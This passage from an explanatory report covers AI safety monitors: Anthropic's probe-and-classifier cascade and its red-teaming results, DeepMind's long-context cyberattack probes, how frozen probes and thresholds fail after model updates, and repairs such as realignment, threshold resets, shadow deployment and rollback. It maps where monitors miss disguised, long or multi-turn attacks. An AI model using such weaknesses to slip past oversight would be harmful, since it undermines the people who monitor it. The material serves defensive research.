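The probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's scores on attack attempts were less correlated than the scores of two external classifiers. Averaging the probe's logit with the larger classifier's caught more attacks than either one alone or an average of two external classifiers. The researchers chose the proportions of each mixture on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but an equal mixture of probe and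 classifier was close to the best.

The production system uses this combination in a cascade. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange, and if the score exceeds a threshold, an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then computes

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 3, the classifier gives −4, and the system refuses when the final score is above 0, a threshold invented for this example. The final score is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, so the answer continues. With a probe logit of 5, the final score would be 0.95 and the system would stop the answer, even though the classifier scored the exchange as harmless. In the earlier cascade, the final decision depended on the second classifier alone.

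Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. If both figures count the same units, then for every 100,000 exchanges the classifier would check about 5,500 and the system would refuse 50.

The second checks use nearly all of the compute. By the simple calculation used for the earlier cascade, an average exchange took 0.43 units, where one unit is one use of the second classifier. With a first stage that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of exchanges, the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction, and a 40-fold reduction compared with running one exchange classifier on everything. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports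 about 1% extra compute for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

Paid testers then attacked the system for an estimated 1,736 hours, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. That is a rate of about 5 per million attempts, compared with 8.8 for the earlier cascade. No attack got the system to answer all eight test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

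This is the lowest rate of any system in the paper, but it is based on a single discovery. If the production system were as vulnerable as the earlier cascade and discoveries were independent, testers would have made at most one discovery about 48% of the time. For a system as vulnerable as the input and output classifiers, the chance would be about 12%. The test is good evidence that adding the probe saved a great deal of compute without an obvious loss of security, but much weaker evidence that the system became more secure.

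The size of the improvement in refusals depends on which earlier figure is used as the baseline. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives 0.38% and 0.073% for systems with separate input and output classifiers, but these measure different things.

| Rate | System | What the rate counts | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Original classifiers, with rules on chemical weapons | Refusals beyond those of the unguarded model | 5,000 random conversations on Claude.ai |
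| 0.073% | Rebuilt classifiers, with rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | All refusals by the classifiers | Production traffic in the first week after deployment |
| 0.05% | Probe and exchange classifier | Everything the system would have refused | A month of production traffic in shadow mode |

Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured against 0.073%, the drop is about 32%. The single exchange classifier and the earlier cascade refused even less than the production system. Thresholds have a large effect on all these rates. Sharma and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic when they applied their original method to the broader set of weapons.

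Anthropic also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but that figure is the share of all traffic that was flagged, and the paper does not report how many of the flagged queries were harmful. Since harmful queries are rare, the refusal rate on harmless queries can't be much above 0.05%, but it could be lower.

Researchers disagree about whether a probe is harder to bypass than a text classifier. Anthropic argues that attackers can influence a model's answer more easily than its internal representations. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also says that activation monitors are often harder to bypass than text filters, though it recommends using both. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. The production test doesn't show which is harder to bypass,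 because the testers attacked the probe and the classifier together.

Anthropic has apparently kept the design. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Claude Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards also use a probe on all traffic and pass flagged conversations to a trained classifier.

### Probes on very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Detection is difficult because a request to find flaws in one's own code can look much like an attacker's. Each probe reads the activations of one layer in the middle of the model and classifies only the user's input, not the model's answer.

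The main difficulty was the length of the prompts. Gemini accepts more than a million tokens, and the activations for such long texts don't fit into the memory of the machines that train the probes. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained mainly on short prompts, using 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They then tested whether the probes worked on long prompts.

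They made long test prompts by surrounding short requests with entire codebases. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. After removing attacks whose core request also appeared in the training data, they had 436 long attacks left.

The test used nine datasets. Four were harmless: short coding prompts, long coding prompts, short questions about cybersecurity, and longer conversations about it. The other five contained short attacks, long attacks, attacks over several turns, attacks combined with known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised.

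Kramár and colleagues compared monitors by a weighted average of their error rates. False-positive rates on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, miss rates had a weight of 5, and false-positive rates on harmless security questions had a weight of 2. These weights reflect how rare attacks are. The researchers set each probe's threshold to minimise the weighted average on separate validation data.

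| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.13% | 13.69% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.55% | 1.73% | 11.37% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.88% | 9.98% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 9.40% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
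| Selected probe | 1.23% | 3.03% | 8.58% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.06% | 8.58% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.42% | 16.01% | 33.87% | 2.21% |

The mean linear probe missed nearly every long attack because of the same dilution as in the numerical example, on a much larger scale. The attention probe was better on short attacks but still missed 87.88% of the long ones. It flagged none of the long harmless prompts, which contradicts Kramár and colleagues' own claim that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs.

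The moving average corrected the misses but caused false alarms. Because it takes the highest value, each additional token is another chance to cross the threshold. If one harmless position in 100,000 crossed it by chance, independently of the others, a false alarm would occur in about 1% of 1,000-token texts and in almost every 900,000-token text.

The *selected probe* slides a ten-token window along the text, computes an attention-weighted average within each window, and takes the highest result. Each harmful token is averaged with only nine others, so the length of the document doesn't dilute its effect. This cut the miss rate on long attacks to 3.03%, and the probe flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts.

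Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources. The selected probe avoids most of that increase by combining the scores differently. Its advantage depends on the training texts differing from those it sees in use. In a separate test on public datasets, where the training and test texts were of the same kind, the ordinary attention probe did slightly better than the windowed one.

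The selected probe has other weaknesses. It missed 42% of the disguised attacks and 26% of those spread over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% and 14%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Even so, Google has put probes informed by this work into public versions of Gemini.

### Did a probe beat the language models?

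Kramár and colleagues tested a variant of the selected probe that is trained the same way but takes the maximum over single tokens in use. In their main results, its weighted error is 2.50%. That is lower than the error of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (3.71%), the smallest of the three language models, but higher than the errors of Flash (2.04%) and Pro (2.21%). They nevertheless write that this probe outperforms all the language models they tested.

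The claim also fails under an earlier weighting reported in the paper, in which a miss counted one-fifth as much. The variant's 0.95% was slightly worse than Pro's 0.94%, although the selected probe beat both Pro and Flash with 0.88%.

Applying the stated weights equally to all nine datasets does not reproduce the published totals, which probably involve some further weighting. It gives about 3.6% for the variant, 4.1% for Pro and 3.1% for Flash, so the variant beats Pro but still loses to Flash. Elsewhere in the paper, Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro at a fraction of the cost, which fits the results better.

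Comparisons between the best probes are uncertain too. A probe's performance depends partly on its random starting values, so the researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data. They also had AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, try about 2,500 designs. Its final design had an error of 2.53%. When the researchers resampled the training runs, the selected probe beat that design only 51% of the time, so this test doesn't show which is better.

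### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe is most likely to be wrong when its score is neither high nor low, so Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold and immediately flags those that score above the higher one. It sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt that explains what to look for. Anthropic's cascade instead gives every suspicious case a second check, however high the probe's score.

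The search for good thresholds starts with a system in which the language model decides every case. The probe then takes over cases from both ends of the score range, beginning with those where this adds the least error for each language model call saved. This produces a curve of the lowest error the search reached at each number of calls.

At the lowest point on this curve, the system defers about 8% of cases to Flash and makes fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade can outperform the monitor that uses more compute because the two monitors make different mistakes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw the same effect in some of their cascades. They suggest that, with a low first threshold, the first monitor removes many harmless cases that the second would have wrongly flagged, and only a few harmful cases that the second would have caught.

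The advantage in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the systems on the curve. Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the apparent order. They also plotted the curve by trying thresholds on the test data, though they don't consider this a problem because they varied only one quantity. Their error bars treat the cascade's error as an average of the probe's and Flash's errors, weighted by how many cases each decides. Such an average can't be lower than both errors, so the calculation leaves out any gain in accuracy from combining the two.

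The cost saving is much clearer, although the paper is inconsistent about its size. In the main figure, 8% of cases are deferred, while an appendix gives about 3% for what it describes as the same system. Another passage says that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost, which would mean deferring about 2% of cases if each costs the same. Depending on which number is right, the cascade is between 12 and 50 times cheaper than having Flash read everything.

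## What happens to a monitor when the model beneath it is updated

Developers often update deployed models by compressing them to save money, training them further on new data, or replacing them with the next release. A *frozen monitor* is one they leave unchanged during such an update, including its threshold. How well it works after the update depends mostly on what it takes as input.

An external classifier can usually stay in place, because it still receives ordinary text and gives the same text the same score. But its error rates may change if the new model phrases its answers differently or makes different mistakes.

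A probe is different because developers fitted its weights to the old model's activations x. In the earlier example, a request produced activations of 2 and −1, which gave a score of 0.82. If the same request produces 1.2 and −0.6 in the updated model, the logit falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the score to 0.62. With a threshold of 0.7, the unchanged probe now misses a request that it used to catch. A frozen monitor whose performance has fallen because the protected model changed is called a *stale monitor*.

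### Compression and fine-tuning

*Quantization* stores a model's weights with fewer bits each, for example 4 instead of 16, to save memory. *LoRA fine-tuning* keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, whose output is added to that of the original weights. A typical adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix. *QLoRA* trains such an adapter on a quantized model.

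Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how these updates affect frozen linear probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan tested four monitors, for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse. The study completed 2,520 test cells, each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and random training sample. It counted a drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 as large.

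| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drop | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization (SmoothQuant) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

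A plausible explanation, which Duan suggests but does not prove, is that quantization is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it. Merging the adapter into the model's weights instead of running it alongside the model made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the training and not from how the operator serves the model.

The higher figure for QLoRA is harder to interpret because Duan tested QLoRA only with an adapter trained for safety, while the LoRA figures average over three adapters with different purposes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) used the same kind of training data for both methods, and neither was consistently worse on Qwen2.5-7B. When the training set had 256 examples, ordinary probes lost 4.8 AUROC points after QLoRA and 8.1 after LoRA. When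 it had 512, they lost 5.8 after QLoRA and 5.1 after LoRA.

The frequency of large drops also varied widely by type of monitor. They occurred in 57.1% of cells for the personal-data monitor, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusals. A third of each monitor's cells involved only quantization, which rarely does damage. In the cells with fine-tuning, the published counts imply a large drop at least 82% of the time for the personal-data monitor. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning specifically changed how the models handle personal data.

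However, a refusal monitor can still perform worse after the model is updated. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on XSTest, the prompt set Duan also used for the refusal monitor, and then fine-tuned the models on refusals. Their ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 AUROC points.

Duan also trained a model to predict which monitors would go stale, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. When only 30% of the cells could be rechecked, this method found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler selection methods. On a protected model absent from its training data, however, its ranking was hardly better than one based on past averages. An operator can use the predictions to decide what to check first, but not as a substitute for checking.

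In most cases the updated model still contained the information the monitor needed. In a sample of 42 cells, retraining the probe on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. This suggests a repair that takes less work than retraining, called *realignment*. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that converts each new activation vector x into an approximation of the old one. The probe then takes Ax as input instead of x, and its weights stay unchanged.

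Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, of which 111 were stale enough to need repair. It repaired all 111 without new labels. The criterion was lenient, requiring recovery of only half the lost AUROC, but the actual recovery was much better. The personal-data monitor returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Matrices fitted to wrongly paired prompts made performance worse, so correct pairing was essential.

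### When the threshold stops working

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so these results do not show how many false alarms a frozen monitor raises after an update. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim froze the threshold as well. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. Their main results cover 18 test cases from 16 updates, two of which they tested on two datasets.

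| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 17.4 times | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 times | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last step of chat training | 1.06 times | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 times | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

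In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is slightly higher than these two rates imply because it averages the ratios from 1,000 splits of the harmless prompts.) For every million harmless requests, the monitor would raise about 151,000 false alarms instead of about 10,000. It would also catch twice as many harmful requests, but only because it flags far more requests overall.

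The failure in the last row is more dangerous because it is easy to overlook. The monitor misses almost two-thirds of the harmful prompts, up from about a quarter, and raises very few false alarms. An operator who watches only the number of alarms might mistake this for an improvement.

AUROC does not reveal either failure. It changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases, and it fell slightly in both Mistral cases even though the thresholds failed in opposite directions. None of the 18 monitors was stale by Duan's criteria.

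### Why AUROC misses the change

Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If the scores for harmful prompts are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation and a mean of 2, the monitor catches 37% of harmful prompts and has an AUROC of 0.92.

Suppose an update raises every score by 1. Harmless prompts now reach the threshold if they score at least 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and 9.2% of them do. The AUROC remains 0.92, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the prompts' ranking.

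| Change in every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 9% | 0.92 |
| 0 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 75% | 0.92 |

An update can also spread the scores out. If Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, μ the new mean of the harmless scores and σ their new standard deviation, the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold T is

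1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ).

With μ = 1 and σ = 1.2, this comes to 13.5%. An update that multiplied every score by 1.2 and then added 1 would produce exactly this result without changing the AUROC.

This simple account fits most of the measured changes. Shire and Kim registered predictions for 63 combinations of update and layer before seeing any evaluation scores. Changes in the mean and standard deviation together accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 combinations, compared with 46 for the change in the mean alone. Many of these rates were easy to explain because they had hardly changed. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the mean and standard deviation accounted for 17.

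With a looser threshold, the false-positive rate rises by a smaller multiple, but the problem remains. If the monitor originally flags 5% of harmless prompts, the same shift of one standard deviation raises this to 26%. That is about five times the original rate instead of nine, but many more false alarms in total. In the study, false positives at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases with a 1% threshold and in five with a 5% threshold.

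The shift also matters in a cascade. The probe in Anthropic's production system passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. If scores like these rose by one standard deviation, such a probe would pass on about 27%, and the second classifier would use about five times as much compute. If they fell as much, it would pass on only 0.5%, and most of the suspicious exchanges would never reach the second classifier.

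### How often updates cause this

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cases that Shire and Kim tested, but most of those updates turned a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. An operator who already runs a chat model is more likely to replace it with another chat model. Eight of the later tests covered such updates. In six, the false-positive rate stayed between half and double its old value, in one it more than doubled, and in one it fell almost to zero.

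These eight tests are the better guide for most operators, but they are few. The first group of tests also used a different prompt format, so the researchers can't attribute the difference between the groups to the kind of update alone. They report that a concurrent anonymous study similarly found that thresholds drifted less when the update started from a model already trained for chat.

The two studies found different changes in AUROC. Shire and Kim also made their own LoRA updates of Mistral-7B, and the median change in AUROC was about −0.009, a quarter of the −0.037 in Duan's LoRA tests. Shire and Kim could not explain the difference, because the models, data and tasks all differed. The choice of layer may contribute. Shire and Kim's main results use the layer that worked best before the update, and they found larger drops at other layers, up to 0.106. Duan counted six fixed layers equally,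 including some that an operator might not have chosen. The 43% in Duan's table is therefore a share of all tested combinations, and the risk for one well-chosen probe could be much lower.

### Realigning, resetting and retraining

The operator *resets the threshold* by scoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model and picking the value that flags the intended share of them. In the shift example, this moves the threshold from 2.33 to 3.33 and restores the original false positive and detection rates. A reset can't restore lost separation between harmless and harmful scores. If the update had raised harmless scores by 1 but harmful scores by only 0.5, a reset would return the false positive rate to 1%, but the monitor would catch 20% of harmful prompts instead of 37%.

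| Repair | What the operator needs | What it restores | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realigning activations | The same unlabelled prompts processed by both models | Most of the lost AUROC | The false-positive rate |
| Resetting the threshold | Stored harmless prompts and the updated model | The intended false-positive rate | The miss rate |
| Retraining the probe | Labelled harmful and harmless prompts | Most of the lost AUROC | The threshold, until the operator sets a new one |

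With 1,000 stored prompts, resetting brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine of the first cases that Shire and Kim tested, but it did not always restore the old detection rate. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, the monitor caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

Realignment had the opposite weakness. The researchers fitted the matrix A by ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small coefficients, and kept the old threshold. The AUROC stayed high, but the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. One likely reason is that regression predictions vary less than the values they predict, which changes how many scores reach an extreme threshold. Restricting the matrix to rotations and reflections worked better, but the rate still missed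 its target by that much in 13 of the 27 tests.

Duan found that realignment was enough and that no monitor needed its scores recalibrated, but judged success by AUROC, which can't reveal a wrong threshold. An operator who realigns a probe should expect to reset the threshold as well.

Retraining is the most thorough repair, but it takes the most work and isn't always worth it. In most of the updates that Shire and Kim studied, a newly trained probe would have changed the AUROC by less than 0.01, so the monitor mainly needed a new threshold.

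An operator can use live traffic instead of stored prompts, for example by choosing a threshold that flags the same share of requests as before, but this works only while the share of harmful requests stays constant. In one set of tests, harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic between the two measurements. The new threshold was then so high that the monitor caught only 21% to 23% of them on one of the datasets.

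The same stored prompts can show whether the monitor needs repair. Shire and Kim tested 156 combinations of update and layer to find those in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. Counting the stored harmless prompts that reached the old threshold identified 94% of these cases and correctly ruled out 89% of the others. A rule based on AUROC identified 2%. Comparing the two models' activations directly was no more useful. The Llama update that tripled the false-positive rate still scored at least 0.993 out of 1 on a standard similarity measure at every layer.

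The number of prompts limits the accuracy of this count. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% threshold, about 10 should reach the threshold, but chance could easily make that 4 or 16. With 5,000 prompts, the expected count is 50 and the usual range is about 36 to 64, or measured rates of 0.7% to 1.3%.

A corrupted reference set or a hostile update can defeat these label-free checks, so operators also need to protect the stored prompts and keep labelled harmful prompts for testing.

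### Reusing a probe on a different model

Some updates replace most of what the model learned in its final training. In *distillation*, for example, developers train a smaller model on text written by a stronger one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then ran each probe unchanged on two successors of its base model, a chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

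The probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. If two equally spread groups of scores rotate by an angle θ relative to the probe, the distance between their means shrinks to cos θ of its original size. For 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to 0.90. In practice, the probes on the distilled models kept between 88% and 98% of the available separation. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probes don't read.

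A probe can transfer well to an updated model and still be a weak detector. On an independent set of prompts, the original probes reached AUROCs of only 0.67 to 0.84, while a simple classifier that counted sequences of characters reached 0.64. The Llama 3.1 probe beat that classifier by just 0.03. The threshold was also a problem, because the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Tsatsos therefore recommends measuring transfer directly and recalibrating the threshold on each new dataset.

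A monitor that reads activations is much harder to move to a model from another family, because the new model's activations may not correspond to the old ones, even if there are equally many. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and activations per layer, the probes did no better than chance on general-knowledge questions.

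Their alternative is a *relative representation*. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and run them through each model. For a new text, they join the activations from all layers into one long list u, do the same for each anchor to get a list v, and compute the angle

arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on these angles in one model can run on another without new labels, as long as the new model has processed the anchors once.

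For a model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations, comparing one list with 300 anchors takes about 79 million operations, roughly 300 times as many as a linear probe on all layers. That is only about 1% of what a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses for each token.

On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' AUROC margin above the chance level of 0.5. For safety monitoring, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on the other. Bakker and Louizos found larger losses in how many harmful cases the probes caught at a false-positive rate of 10%.

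The probes did worse on some models from outside the group used to develop them. On Gemma 3 12B, the two safety AUROCs were 0.63 and 0.73, although the first is uncertain because the newer models rarely gave unsafe answers. A transferred probe for predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct had an AUROC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, which is close to guessing. A probe trained on that model reached 0.79, so the model did contain information that the transferred probe failed to detect. An operator can't tell from the method alone whether a particular transfer will work, and so still needs labelled examples from the new model to test it.

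Probes that use relative representations also lost little performance when the same model was fine-tuned. On Qwen2.5-7B, their AUROC fell by 0.1 to 1.2 points, compared with 4.8 to 8.1 for ordinary probes. The anchors may not explain the whole difference, because the anchored probes combined six layers, while the figures for ordinary probes are averages over probes that each read one layer. Anchored probes that read only one layer lost even more than ordinary ones on this model, which suggests that much of the benefit came from combining layers.

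### A revalidation procedure

These studies support the individual steps below, but none tested the whole sequence. They also used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and usually far fewer, so the numbers may differ for larger commercial systems.

1. Before the update, store several thousand harmless prompts that resemble real traffic, and a labelled set of harmful prompts that nobody used to train the probe. Restrict who can change either set. Record the monitor's false-positive rate and miss rate on them, and keep the old model available.

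2. Check every probe after any fine-tuning or new release. A quantized model needs at least a quick check, because large drops were rare but did occur. If there are too many probes to check at once, start with those for personal data and other narrow targets.

3. Run the stored prompts through the updated model in exactly the format it will receive in use, including any system prompt. Count how many harmless prompts reach the old threshold and how many harmful ones do not, and compute the AUROC.

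4. If the AUROC has held but the error rates have moved, reset the threshold on the stored harmless prompts. If the AUROC has fallen, try realignment first and then reset the threshold. Retrain the probe if it still misses too many harmful prompts.

5. Measure both error rates again on prompts that played no part in the repair. An external classifier needs this measurement too, using answers written by the updated model.

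6. Run the repaired monitor in shadow mode on live traffic before its alarms trigger interventions, and have people review a sample that includes cases it did not flag. Until then, keep the old model and its monitor in service, or use an external classifier to cover the gap.

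## Changing or switching off a monitor while the model stays the same

An operator can also keep the model and change the monitor. This usually takes less work than retraining a large model, but it can affect the safety of the whole system just as much. The table lists changes that the company whose language model pays invoices could make without altering the model's weights.

| Change | Example | What to measure again |
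|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Raise an alarm at 0.45 instead of 0.65 | False-positive rate, miss rate, and the load on reviewers or a second classifier |
| Written policy | Let auditors see suppliers' bank details | Verdicts on cases just inside and just outside the exception, and on the unchanged rules |
| Classifier | Install a retrained version | Both error rates, after setting a new threshold |
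| Intervention | Send flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them | Whether the weaker model's answers are safe and useful |
| Users covered | Exempt the security staff | Both error rates for the remaining users, the identity check, and what an exempt user could do |

Editing the policy text is enough only if the guard model reads its policy at run time. Other classifiers need retraining.

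An operator may stop blocking the requests a monitor flags and send them to a weaker second model instead. This leaves the monitor's error rates on the same requests unchanged but changes the consequences of an alarm. A false alarm now gives the user a weaker answer instead of none, while a correct alarm sends a harmful request to the second model. The operator therefore has to test that model on the requests that set off alarms.

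Exempting some users from a monitor can change its error rates even though the monitor stays the same. Suppose security staff send 10,000 of a million harmless requests, and the monitor flags 20% of their requests but only 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is about 0.3%. Exempting the security staff lowers it to 0.1%.

### Shadow deployment

In *shadow deployment*, the system sends each live request to both the old monitor and the new one and records both verdicts, but acts only on the old monitor's. The clinical framework *ClinGuard* starts this way, and Anthropic ran its cascade of a probe and a classifier in shadow mode for a month.

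The most useful records are those where the monitors disagree. Suppose that, out of a million requests, the old monitor flags 500 and the new one flags 300, including 200 that both flag. Reviewers then need to check only the 400 requests that only one monitor flagged.

| Flagged by | Requests | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor only | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| New monitor only | 100 | 90 | 10 |

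The new monitor would have raised 195 fewer false alarms (285 − 90) and missed five more harmful requests (15 − 10). If the reviewers judged correctly, these differences are exact for this traffic, because the monitors agree on everything else. The operator can then decide whether the reduction in false alarms justifies the extra misses.

This comparison doesn't give either monitor's miss rate, because some harmful requests may have passed both. Reviewers would have to look for those in traffic that neither monitor flagged, but harmful requests may be so rare there that even a large sample contains none. Measuring the miss rates therefore still requires a labelled set of harmful test cases.

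Shadow mode also can't show how people would respond to the new monitor. A user might rephrase a blocked request, and an attacker might learn from the block. If the old monitor stops an answer partway through, the new one can judge only the part produced so far. On a machine, the new monitor never triggers the fallback, so shadow mode doesn't test the handover.

Operators can next let the new monitor act on a small share of traffic to see how users respond. Keeping the share small limits the damage if something goes wrong, as long as operators can quickly return to the old version.

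### Rollback

*Rollback* means restoring an earlier version after a new one does worse. To roll back a monitor, the operator has to have kept the old classifier with its threshold, policy and settings, and has to notice that something is wrong.

Qin and colleagues, whose shield prevented a simulated robot from finishing its tasks, also measured how well rollback works, but for updates to the robot's learned skills rather than to its monitor. The task was to fit a peg into a hole using two arms. In each of four training runs, they damaged three updates by adding random noise to the weights, then compared ways of releasing the updates.

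| Release policy | Damaged versions caught | Average loss of reward at the damaged update | Undamaged versions rejected or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | None | 14.5% | None |
| Test each version before release | 12 of 12 | None | 22.5% rejected |
| Release everything, roll back after a large drop | 9 of 12 | 17.6% | None |

The test before release ran the old and new versions for 30 fresh episodes each. It accepted the new version if its average reward was no more than 10% below the old one's. The test's perfect score is weak evidence, because Qin and colleagues had chosen damage that reduced the reward by 16% to 36% in these tests. Its rejections of undamaged versions are more informative. It rejected none of them in two of the runs, but 40% and 50% in the others, and nobody knows how many of the rejected versions were improvements.

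Rollback took effect when the reward in use fell more than 15% below its recent median. It missed three of twelve cases, all in the same run, where the drops were 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%. The result is therefore closer to three successes in four runs than to nine in twelve independent trials. In a further experiment with milder damage, the smaller drops never triggered a rollback, because the rule was set to tolerate them. Qin and colleagues conclude that the test should come first, with rollback as a backup, since rollback can react only after a bad version is in use.

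A robot's reward falls when its skills get worse, but a monitor that starts missing more harmful requests may only raise fewer alarms, as one of the Mistral probes did. This makes it harder to tell when to roll back a monitor, so an automatic rollback needs regular tests on known harmful cases as well as a count of alarms. A rollback also can't recall an answer that a user has already read, and an old probe may no longer fit if the protected model has changed since.

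### One model with different safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same underlying weights, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 is for general use and has additional classifiers. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and only approved organisations can use it.

At launch, Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (attempts to collect the model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers it and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that the earlier cascade flagged.

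The same alarm has a different effect for developers who connect their own software to the model. By default, the system blocks the request and returns a reason, but the developer can choose to have Opus answer instead. A test of the app therefore doesn't show what would happen to an invoice agent blocked halfway through its work.

For cybersecurity, Fable has a cascade of a probe and a classifier, like Anthropic's earlier production system. Anthropic also put this arrangement around Opus 4.8 so that more people could attack it in a public competition. Anthropic reused the classifier but had to train a new probe on Opus 4.8's activations.

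Because the two versions share their weights, Anthropic could test the model with and without the monitor. *ExploitBench* measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5 without safeguards reached an average of 10.75 of 16 milestones, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at these tasks, after an average of 27 turns.

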